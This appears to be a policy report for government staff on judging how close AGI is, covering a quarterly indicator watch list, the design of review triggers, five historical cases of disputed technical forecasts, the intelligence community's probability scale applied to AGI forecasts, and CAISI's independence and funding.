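People who expect AGI soon often argue that companies would not spend so much unless they knew something. Furman puts the US data-center buildout at roughly $840 billion a year, a larger share of the economy than the telecom boom of the late 1990s. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that the economist Jared Bernstein counts more than $1 trillion of industry spending since 2024 and about $6 trillion planned through 2030.

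The companies' investment in AI is good evidence that they expect it to be very profitable, but they could profit without AGI. Bernstein estimates that the industry needs revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. It might earn that much from tools that make office workers everywhere somewhat more productive. Companies may also invest because they fear falling behind a competitor, and whole industries have overestimated demand before.

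A crash wouldn't prove that AI had stopped improving, either. In Krugman (2026), *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*, Bernstein calls the boom "probably a bubble" but also thinks AI may transform productivity. Furman points out that customers can easily switch from one company's model to another's. Competition could therefore keep prices and profits low, and investors could lose money, even if the models were extraordinarily capable.

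Revenue is a better indicator than investment because customers are paying for what AI can do for them now. Bernstein puts revenue at just under $300 billion, so it would have to grow roughly seven- to tenfold to reach the range he thinks necessary. Staff should check where the money comes from, because Bernstein worries about circular financing, such as a chip maker investing in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's products. They should also separate spending commitments from actual spending, since companies may cancel or renegotiate commitments. Publicly traded companies report revenue and major commitments in regular securities filings, where false figures carry legal risk.

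### Whether an indicator should trigger a response

A trigger is a preset level of an indicator at which officials review or change a policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far off.

But they also warn against using indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and become too capable for tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

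The Federation of American Scientists puts more trust in thresholds. In January it suggested that agencies define advanced AI by operational abilities, such as automating much of research and development, working alone for long periods or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. Observable signposts would show when systems were nearing these abilities. In May the Federation proposed tying a small set of indicators to decision points so that policymakers would respond sooner.

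The two organizations mainly differ over how much officials should promise in advance. RAND's history can also be read in the Federation's favor. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the response open. A false alarm would then take up a few weeks of staff time, whereas one that triggered an automatic licensing rule or chip ban could cost billions of dollars.

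Even a trigger for a review needs careful wording. AI had already passed RAND's 50 percent mark at Anthropic by August if "substantially automating" means doing large chunks of the work, but it was only about halfway to it if the phrase means leading the work. RAND's software trigger is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify a success rate. At 50 percent success, agents could reach two-week tasks on METR's tests by the spring of 2027, but on OpenAI's own research tasks they were probably still at two or three hours in October.

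Triggers also give people a reason to manipulate the number. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If reaching 50 percent brought new regulation, a company that rated its own research would have a reason to report 49. Officials should therefore base triggers on results that outsiders can check.

A committee might write, "If METR or CAISI reports that an AI agent completes two-week software projects 80 percent of the time, we will hold a briefing within 60 days and reconsider every policy that assumes AGI is more than ten years away."

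Labor policy needs an earlier trigger than mass unemployment. Sarma and colleagues note that improving unemployment insurance and retraining programs takes years of legislative and administrative work. A widening gap for young workers could prompt Congress to start that work, even if it decides later how much to spend.

### A one-page watch list

Staff can update most of this list every quarter, recording the exact definition next to each number so that a change in wording doesn't look like a change in AI. They should be cautious about reacting when only one indicator moves. If test results rise while business adoption stays flat, companies may be slow to adopt AI, or the tests may overstate what AI can do. The freelance index helps distinguish these explanations because it uses projects that clients paid for.

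| Indicator and recent value | Source | How often to look | What a rise would mean | What a stall would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that agents complete with 80 percent success (about 3 hours in May 2026) | METR | Every quarter | Agents can take on longer work with less supervision | Slower progress, or a test with too few hard tasks left |
| Capability index of public models | Epoch AI | Every quarter | If growth speeds up, faster progress inside the companies is reaching their products | If scores stop rising, progress has slowed or companies are holding back their best models |
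| Share of AI research done with no human involved (none found at Anthropic in August) | Anthropic, checked by outside evaluators | Every quarter | Early AGI dates become more likely | AI still depends on human judgment |
| Freelance projects completed to a professional standard (41.3 percent in November) | Remote Labor Index | After each major model release | Gains on tests carry over to paid work | Tests may exaggerate practical ability |
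| Ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons | CAISI and incident reports | After each major model release | Security rules need review now, whenever AGI arrives | Limited reassurance, since testers may have missed some abilities |
| Businesses using AI (25.0 percent in late 2026) | U.S. Census Bureau | Every quarter | AI is spreading, whether or not it is becoming more capable | Businesses face obstacles or see little benefit |
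| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs (19 percent in June) | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Twice a year | AI may be replacing junior staff, unless a recession explains it | Little further effect on hiring so far |
| AI industry revenue (just under $300 billion) compared with investment | Company securities filings | Every quarter | Customers find AI increasingly worth paying for | A bubble is more likely, but AI may still be improving |

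## How officials handled earlier disputed technical forecasts

In the past, American officials have had to act on technical forecasts that specialists disputed. The outcomes of five such cases are now clear, and declassified estimates, official histories and original reports show what advisers knew at the time.

### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1941

In July 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner asked Albert Einstein to help interest the US government in uranium, whose atoms release energy when they split. That fall Alexander Sachs took the idea to President Roosevelt with a supporting letter from Einstein. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, as Smyth recounts in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee, and its other two members were Army and Navy ordnance officers.

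The most important dispute was over whether anyone could build a bomb in time to affect the war. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence thought the government was moving far too slowly. James Conant, a senior defense research official, had by his own account argued for shelving the project until after the war (Nuclear Museum, *Moving Forward*, 2014). Vannevar Bush, who directed defense research, made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs and asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside review, according to the government history *The Manhattan Project*.

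In May 1941, reviewers led by the physicist Arthur Compton estimated a separate date for each military use of atomic energy in the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Uranium Committee*. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory from 1943. Ships could run on atomic power no sooner than three years after the first chain reaction, the self-sustaining splitting of atoms on which all three uses depended. Atomic bombs were unlikely before 1945. The reviewers thought these dates were more likely to be too early than too late. They recommended six months of intensive work followed by another review, and acknowledged that the results might show the project no longer deserved the effort.

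A second Academy report in July disappointed Bush, but within days he received a draft from a British group codenamed the MAUD Committee. The British estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would be enough for an enormous explosion. They thought existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the draft's influence to its concrete production plans and its authors' standing in Washington.

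Bush still wanted the British figures checked. He added engineers to the Academy's committee and told Compton to work out how much uranium a bomb would need and how destructive it would be. In November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The range was wide mainly because nobody had accurately measured how readily uranium-235 captures fast neutrons, and the reviewers listed the experiments that would narrow it. They expected a significant number of bombs in three or four years if the government made every possible effort, and put the cost very roughly at $80 million to $130 million.

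In December Bush took direct charge of the program and appointed new leaders, according to the Department of Energy. The reorganized uranium committee first met on December 18, according to the Nuclear Museum. The attack on Pearl Harbor eleven days earlier had made large-scale work inevitable.

The first test took place in July 1945, three years and eight months after the November review. The Academy was therefore right about the date, and the British were about two years too early. But the project cost many times what the Academy had estimated. The Academy's date also depended on the government pursuing the bomb. If the government had followed Conant's earlier advice, there would have been no American bomb in 1945, and nobody could have shown that the forecast was wrong.

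### The Soviet bomb, 1946 to 1949

In October 1946 analysts at what became the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to make an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. They revisited the question regularly and each time leaned further towards 1953. In July 1948 they told the president that mid-1953 was the most probable date. They considered mid-1950 the earliest date "remotely possible" (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate.

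Hardly anyone disputed the American forecasts. British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, which was closer to the actual date, but it also assumed that the Soviets were short of good uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the high-grade ore elsewhere and restricted exports of processing equipment. American analysts then assumed that the restrictions were working.

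The best evidence against this assumption came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany. A source there reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers showed rail cars leaving for a Soviet uranium plant, wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures, and samples were pure enough for this use. The calcium shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

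In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that this looked like supplies for two large plutonium reactors. But they calculated that the Soviets had too little ore for a project of that size, so they concluded that the project was going badly. They could just as reasonably have concluded that their estimate of the reserves was too low. It came from prewar geological surveys, and the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

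The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. That left out several Soviet advantages, including captured German scientists, espionage, published American research, and the knowledge that a bomb could work. None of the roughly 80 estimates the office produced between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Early in 1949, an outside committee criticized the office's lack of coordination in scientific intelligence.

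The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949. The most probable date in the forecast, mid-1953, was too late by nearly four years, and even the earliest possible date was too late by ten months. The United States learned of the test by detecting and identifying traces of the explosion, an ability that apparently surprised the Soviets, according to the History News Network. President Truman announced the test on September 23. The National Security Archive notes that a CIA paper produced three days earlier, and three weeks after the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

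A week after the announcement, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained of an "almost total failure" and blamed it on reasoning from prewar geology. The agency broke up the responsible office the following year, partly because of this failure.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which had enough range to reach the United States. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that mass production had begun, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a once-secret CIA history, describes what followed.

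In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. Air Force intelligence dissented and expected 640 by mid-1963, because it believed Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would pay for it. The Army and Navy favored the low end of the range for 1961.

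The dispute soon became political. Eisenhower's defense secretary testified in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, explaining that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. At a Senate hearing a week later, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. John F. Kennedy made the gap a major issue in that year's presidential campaign, while newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, as a National Security Agency employee recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981).

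Officials tried several ways of assessing the forecast, and the most useful revision of the period came from comparing the predicted number of Soviet test flights with the actual number. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts predicted that the Soviets would carry out 20 to 30 more test flights by the following July. By August 1959 they had carried out only 15. The panel dropped the idea that the Soviets were running a crash program and called their pace "deliberate".

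After the hearing, the CIA director, Allen Dulles, ordered the agencies to re-examine their evidence together. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not shared, and an interagency committee insisted on seeing it. Analysts checked about 95 possible locations. They could confirm only the known test range, and they classed four others as possible and most of the rest as doubtful or negative.

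The CIA's missile analysts also asked American contractors what a large missile program looks like from outside. They concluded that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but they found no sign of either. The Air Force replied that intelligence collection was missing the evidence. Nobody could rule that out, since American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites, which ended the flights.

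The next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960, went worse. The agencies had no new evidence and could not agree on one projection, so they printed three. The CIA director projected 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. Agencies also added 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

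Less than three weeks later, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. Over the following year, three kinds of new information arrived. Satellite pictures improved until analysts could identify launch complexes and rule out many suspected ones. Evidence from the test range, including a disastrous explosion in October 1960, showed that the Soviets were developing a smaller second missile. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's supposedly large missile force hardly existed.

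In September 1961 the agencies cut their count to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still thought there were about 50. The table compares the projections with the launcher count that analysts later established. The mid-1961 figures for August 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

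| Estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10 to 25 (as of September) | 75 to 125 |
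| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The analysts had assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile they kept testing. But that missile was huge and its fuel could not stay in it for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for the smaller one. Once analysts understood this, their forecast for mid-1963 was accurate too. The same photographs confirmed their existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe. The agencies had therefore misjudged one weapon rather than exaggerated Soviet strength in general.

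### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating selected sentences, and the translations read well. Automatic translation excited scholars and administrators, and the government spent about $20 million on it and closely related subjects over roughly a decade. The aim was to translate foreign technical papers into English that readers could not distinguish from an American scientist's writing.

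By 1963 opinion had split on whether machine translation would work. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which were all paying for the research, jointly requested an independent review. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The three agencies funded the committee, but its members came from universities and research organizations.

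ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is a good example of how to examine a disputed technology, because the committee started with the work the machines were supposed to do. The report drew on a study in which people read the same Russian documents in human and machine translations. In physics, compared with readers of the human translation, readers of the raw machine version were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. When people corrected the machine's output first, comprehension was still 13 percent lower.

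The committee also compared costs and delivery times. An Air Force unit that corrected machine output by hand spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Outside contractors charged $33 for the same amount, and a government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for work that experts judged better. The Air Force unit took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the translation service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

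Pierce and his colleagues then asked whether the government was short of translators and found that it was not. The translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

*Languages and Machines*, the 1966 ALPAC report, printed passages from a Russian article on space biology as translated by four systems then current, to show how misleading the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration of machine translation had been. One system rendered guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The demonstration's sentences were easier to read than any of these passages, though they were ten years older, because the researchers who ran the demonstration had chosen them.

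The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It considered a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but not impossible. Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day, but nobody could say when, because machines would first have to "understand" the text.

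ALPAC recommended less support for short-term work on translation, but it did not want to end research on language and computers. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centers. The Academy released this advice with the report because some people feared that the report alone would end support for the whole field. Their fear was reasonable because, as Hutchins (1996) notes in a reassessment, most of the funded work on language and computers had been on full-scale machine translation.

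Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation, including Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic says the impact of the ALPAC report has been somewhat exaggerated, because projects such as one at Wayne State University continued.

ALPAC was right about the machine translation of the 1960s and its near-term prospects. Computers now translate scientific text quickly and well, as Yngve expected, but that took decades.

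The committee's judgment of the need for translation has held up less well. It measured how much translation agencies wanted at existing prices, and dismissed demand for a subsidized service because people will take almost any amount of something free. That was a fair reason not to hire more translators in 1965, but a poor guide to the value of the technology, because translation that costs almost nothing serves people who would never have hired a translator. It is impossible to tell from the outcome whether the cuts delayed the technology. With more money, the researchers might have made the missing discoveries sooner, or they might have spent another decade on methods that could not work.

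### The Rumsfeld Commission, 1998

In 1995 the intelligence agencies judged that no developing country would pose an ICBM threat to the United States before 2010. Critics accused them of underestimating how much foreign help and space rockets could contribute to missile programs, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*. Former CIA director Robert Gates reviewed the estimate and found no breach of integrity in the intelligence process, PBS reports. Congress wanted another opinion, so it created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary.

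The leaders of both parties in Congress nominated the Rumsfeld Commission's nine members. Its *Executive Summary* (1998) lists the physicist Richard Garwin, two retired generals and a former CIA director among them. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress asked the members to assess the ballistic missile threat but not to recommend a response. On July 15, 1998, they concluded unanimously that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They based this on programs already under way, and added that the United States might not know about such a decision for several years.

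Supporters of a national missile defense seized on the Rumsfeld Commission's July 1998 warning about ballistic missile threats. Keeny (1998) was skeptical, and his title, *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*, recalled the mistaken "missile gap" claims of 1960. At the end of August, only weeks after the warning, North Korea launched a multistage rocket over Japan, which made the commission look prescient.

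North Korea did not test an ICBM until 2017. If it had already decided to build one when the commission reported, the five-year period ended in 2003, fourteen years before that test. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the commission "spectacularly wrong" about its main premise and says that its report helped kill the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian missile defenses. The agencies' much-criticized 1995 estimate was right about North Korea, whose first ICBM test came seven years after the period the estimate covered.

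The commission never gave a date. Its five years started with a decision by North Korea, and outsiders couldn't observe when North Korea made it. A defender of the commission could therefore reconcile the forecast with almost any outcome by arguing that the decision may have come much later than 1998. Officials could have asked the commissioners to assume that North Korea had already decided and to give the probability of a test by the end of 2003.

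The two forecasts were logically compatible. The commissioners described what a country could do if it tried, while the agencies predicted what would happen. If nobody decided to try until 2005, "within five years of a decision" and "not before 2010" would both be true. The 1960 argument over the yardstick was also about the difference between what an adversary can do and what it will do.

The August launch was evidence that North Korea was working on long-range rockets, but people on both sides could have expected some kind of launch. A country would need such tests whether it was five years from having an ICBM or nineteen.

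### What the errors had in common

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | British: about two years from July 1941. National Academy: three or four years from November 1941 | First test in July 1945 | British two years too early, Academy right |
| Soviet bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Nearly four years too late |
| Missile gap | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | 4 launchers | 35 to 50 times too high |
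| Machine translation | Nothing useful in immediate prospect | Decades until good automatic translation | Right about the near term |
| North Korean ICBM | Commission: about five years from a decision. 1995 estimate: none before 2010 | First test in 2017 | Commission much too early unless the decision came late, 1995 estimate right |

Some of these forecasts were too alarming, and others were not alarming enough. An official who concluded from the Soviet bomb that experts underestimate rivals would have wrongly believed the Air Force's claim of a missile gap in 1960. An official who then concluded from the missile gap that alarming forecasts are inflated would have done well in 1998, but the same rule would have been disastrous in 1941.

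The middle forecast was not necessarily the most accurate. In August 1960 the CIA director's estimate of the Soviet missile force fell between the Air Force's higher figure and the Army and Navy's lower one, which was still more than twice the true number. The Army and Navy came closest, but that isn't strong evidence that they had better analysts, because they had a reason to prefer a low estimate. They competed for money with the Air Force, which stood to gain from a high one.

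New observations settled more than argument did. The missile dispute went on for more than two years while the agencies reinterpreted much the same evidence, then largely ended within thirteen months of the first satellite photographs. Analysts had needed those photographs to make progress, and in early 1960 the CIA's chief missile analyst, Roland Inlow, had correctly advised that doubling or tripling the number of people studying the question probably wouldn't speed up the work much.

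Observations help only if analysts let them overrule assumptions. The calcium from Bitterfeld was excellent evidence, but analysts explained it away because they trusted their geological assumptions more. The American atomic bomb project is a partial exception to the pattern, since Bush had to decide before anyone had achieved a chain reaction. The 1941 case relied mostly on calculation, but two groups did the calculations separately and specified which measurements were missing.

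### Procedures that helped

Vannevar Bush got better answers from the National Academy of Sciences when he asked narrower questions. He first asked whether uranium research deserved more money, and the reviewers recommended more money and another review. He later asked how large a bomb would have to be and how much damage it would do. The reviewers gave him ranges, a cost estimate and a list of experiments, which he could compare item by item with the British figures.

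Committing in stages also helped officials take the possibility of a bomb seriously before they were sure of it. In May 1941 the reviewers proposed six months of fairly cheap work, with a fixed date for reconsidering. Under the November review's plan, engineers would likewise build and test trial units before the government spent any large sum on separating uranium.

The most useful thing the missile panel did was to predict a number of test flights and then count them. The CIA's analysts on the Soviet bomb had no such check, because only an explosion could show that their predicted date was wrong. They reissued the same date for more than a year.

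Asking what else would have to be true if a forecast were right also helped. Building 500 missile launchers would have required hundreds of thousands of Soviet workers, so the lack of any trace of them was evidence, though not proof, that the Soviets weren't building that many. The Army's intelligence chief made this point in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, objecting that his colleagues had set aside the negative evidence as insufficient and so overestimated the Soviet force.

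Printing dissents with numbers attached showed readers how uncertain the forecast was. A president who read in August 1960 that the Soviets would have 200, 400 or 700 launchers could see that his advisers didn't know how many there would be, which an average of about 430 would have hidden. Making the Air Force hand over its list of suspected sites was just as important, because until then nobody else could test the evidence behind the highest number.

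ALPAC compared machine translation with the translation service people were already using. Though impressive compared with no translation at all, machine translation looked poor by this standard because the existing service was cheaper, faster and better. The committee also tested machine translation on ordinary documents instead of the sponsors' examples.

The Rumsfeld Commission was independent and had distinguished members from both parties, yet its unanimous warning misled many of the people who read it. A panel can be unanimous because the evidence is strong, or because its members have found wording loose enough for all of them to sign.

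### Why five cases give no base rate

The share of these forecasts that failed is a poor guide to whether the next one will fail, mainly because the recorded cases are not a representative sample. Historians write about surprises and scandals, and agencies commission studies of their failures. Few people write about a disputed forecast that turned out roughly right and changed nothing.

Suppose officials faced 100 disputed forecasts and 80 turned out about right. If historians wrote about 15 of the 20 failures but only 5 of the 80 successes, three quarters of the forecasts in the history books would be failures, although only one in five forecasts actually failed. Histories could also understate the failure rate, for example if agencies kept their worst estimates secret.

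Five cases, even if chosen at random, would be too few to show how often such forecasts fail. If three of the five had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. It also isn't clear how to count a case that contains several forecasts. For the atomic bomb, the British forecast the wrong date, while the Americans forecast the right date but the wrong cost. Forecasts that are still unresolved, such as when quantum computers will be able to break today's codes, can't be included, so slow technologies are probably underrepresented.

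Danzig argues in *Driving in the Dark* (2011) that long-term predictions about national security are consistently mistaken. He may be right, but testing that would require a sample of forecasts selected without regard to whether they came true, such as every dated technical forecast the intelligence agencies made in a given year.

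## Getting an assessment that does not depend on the companies

Most of the evidence about how close AGI is comes from the companies building it or from evaluators who work there with the companies' permission. When METR examined Anthropic this fall, Anthropic decided what METR could publish. An official who wants a more independent judgment needs analysts who have their own access to the evidence and can state their uncertainty in terms a non-specialist can use.

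### How intelligence analysts state uncertainty

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped lead the office responsible, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant. He recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that they put the chance of an attack anywhere from 20 to 80 percent.

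Kent wanted to give each term a fixed range, with "probable" meaning 75 percent, give or take about 12. Many of his colleagues resisted, and the agencies took decades to adopt a common scale. The current scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis at all US intelligence agencies.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1 to 5 percent |
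| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5 to 20 percent |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20 to 45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55 percent |
| Likely, probable | 55 to 80 percent |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80 to 95 percent |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95 to 99 percent |

The directive also tells analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence and not to state both in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date, but with low confidence, because one good report could change the estimate. If the analyst thinks next month's report is equally likely to move the estimate to 20 or to 80 percent, then 50 percent is the right estimate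 today, but an official who can wait for the report before deciding should do so.

Analysts must also state the assumptions their argument depends on and explain what would follow if those assumptions were wrong. The analysts who misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb would have had to write that their date depended on prewar estimates of Soviet uranium ore. The directive also requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and to note when a judgment has changed since the last report. National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments, also include dissents and name the agencies that hold them.

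The scale is imprecise, since "likely" covers both 56 and 79 percent. It can also mislead. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years could be labeled "very unlikely", which sounds too reassuring for a risk that severe. An office should therefore ask for the number as well as the term.

### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department didn't rule that out, but thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges, but they matched the casing of a small artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

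The CIA wrote at least 15 reports on the tubes between April 2001 and September 2002, many of them only for senior officials. In 2004 the New York Times reported, citing several people who had access to the reports, that none told those officials about the Energy Department's dissent. CIA officials insisted that the reports had described the debate in general terms. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

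The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 did include the dissent. But its opening summary gave the Energy Department's view of the tubes in part of one sentence, in parentheses. The public version stated that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" disagreed. Its readers could not tell that "some" included the government's leading centrifuge experts. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary of the classified version.

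After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets, and found no sign that Iraq had restarted uranium enrichment. The tubes were only one argument for the war, and a better summary might not have changed any votes. But it would have shown members that the people who knew most about centrifuges doubted a central piece of evidence.

A summary of expert opinion on AGI could mislead in the same way. Someone who reads that "most experts doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030" can't tell whether the minority are enthusiasts or the only people who have tested the newest models. Specialists can be wrong too, as the Soviet bomb showed, so a dissent alone isn't conclusive, and the reader still needs to know who holds it and why.

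### Three AGI forecasts in the directive's terms

The forecasts by Kokotajlo, Legg and Erdil in earlier sections translate almost directly into the directive's terms. The suggested confidence levels below describe how well the available evidence would support an analyst who adopted each number, not how sure the forecaster feels.

| Forecast | Likelihood | Confidence | Reasons for the confidence level |
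|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: 50 percent that AI does the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 | Roughly even chance | Low | There is no trend in fully automated research to extend yet |
| Legg: 65 percent for "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Likely | Low | The definition leaves open which tasks count and how many the system may fail |
| Erdil: 20 percent for an intelligence explosion before 2029 | On the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" | Low | Nothing like it has happened before, and specialists disagree about how far a shortage of compute would slow it |

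An assessment has to include the number when it cites a forecast. One analyst could honestly call Erdil's forecast "very unlikely" and another "unlikely", and a reader who saw only those words would think they disagreed.

Written out in full, an assessment that adopted Kokotajlo's number might read:

> There is a roughly even chance (about 50 percent) that by December 31, 2028, AI at one or more frontier companies will do all the research needed to develop new models. We have low confidence in this judgment. Much of the best evidence is inside the companies, and AI agents have so far done poorly at choosing and revising research questions. We assume that companies will not deliberately slow down. If they do, the probability is lower.

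An assessment of only low-confidence judgments would not help much, so analysts should add nearer-term questions they can answer better. For example, they could have high confidence that AI writes most of Anthropic's code. They could have moderate confidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up since October 2025, because METR saw the internal data but few others can check it.

### CAISI

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the government has to an independent tester of AI models. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still common. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may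 threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and also assesses foreign models. Forecasting AGI is not among its listed tasks, but its tests could provide evidence for a forecast.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements earlier, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Because the agreements are voluntary, a company that dislikes CAISI's findings could refuse the next test.

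Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI has also lost two directors this year. The first lasted only days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the second, Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been running the center in addition to NIST.

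In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. CAISI still publishes some work, including draft guidance for evaluating how much AI adds to what people can do, on which NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. But Congress can't learn from this guidance how any model performed.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

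### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress has explicitly told one group of officials to prepare for AGI. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense act ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section in full.

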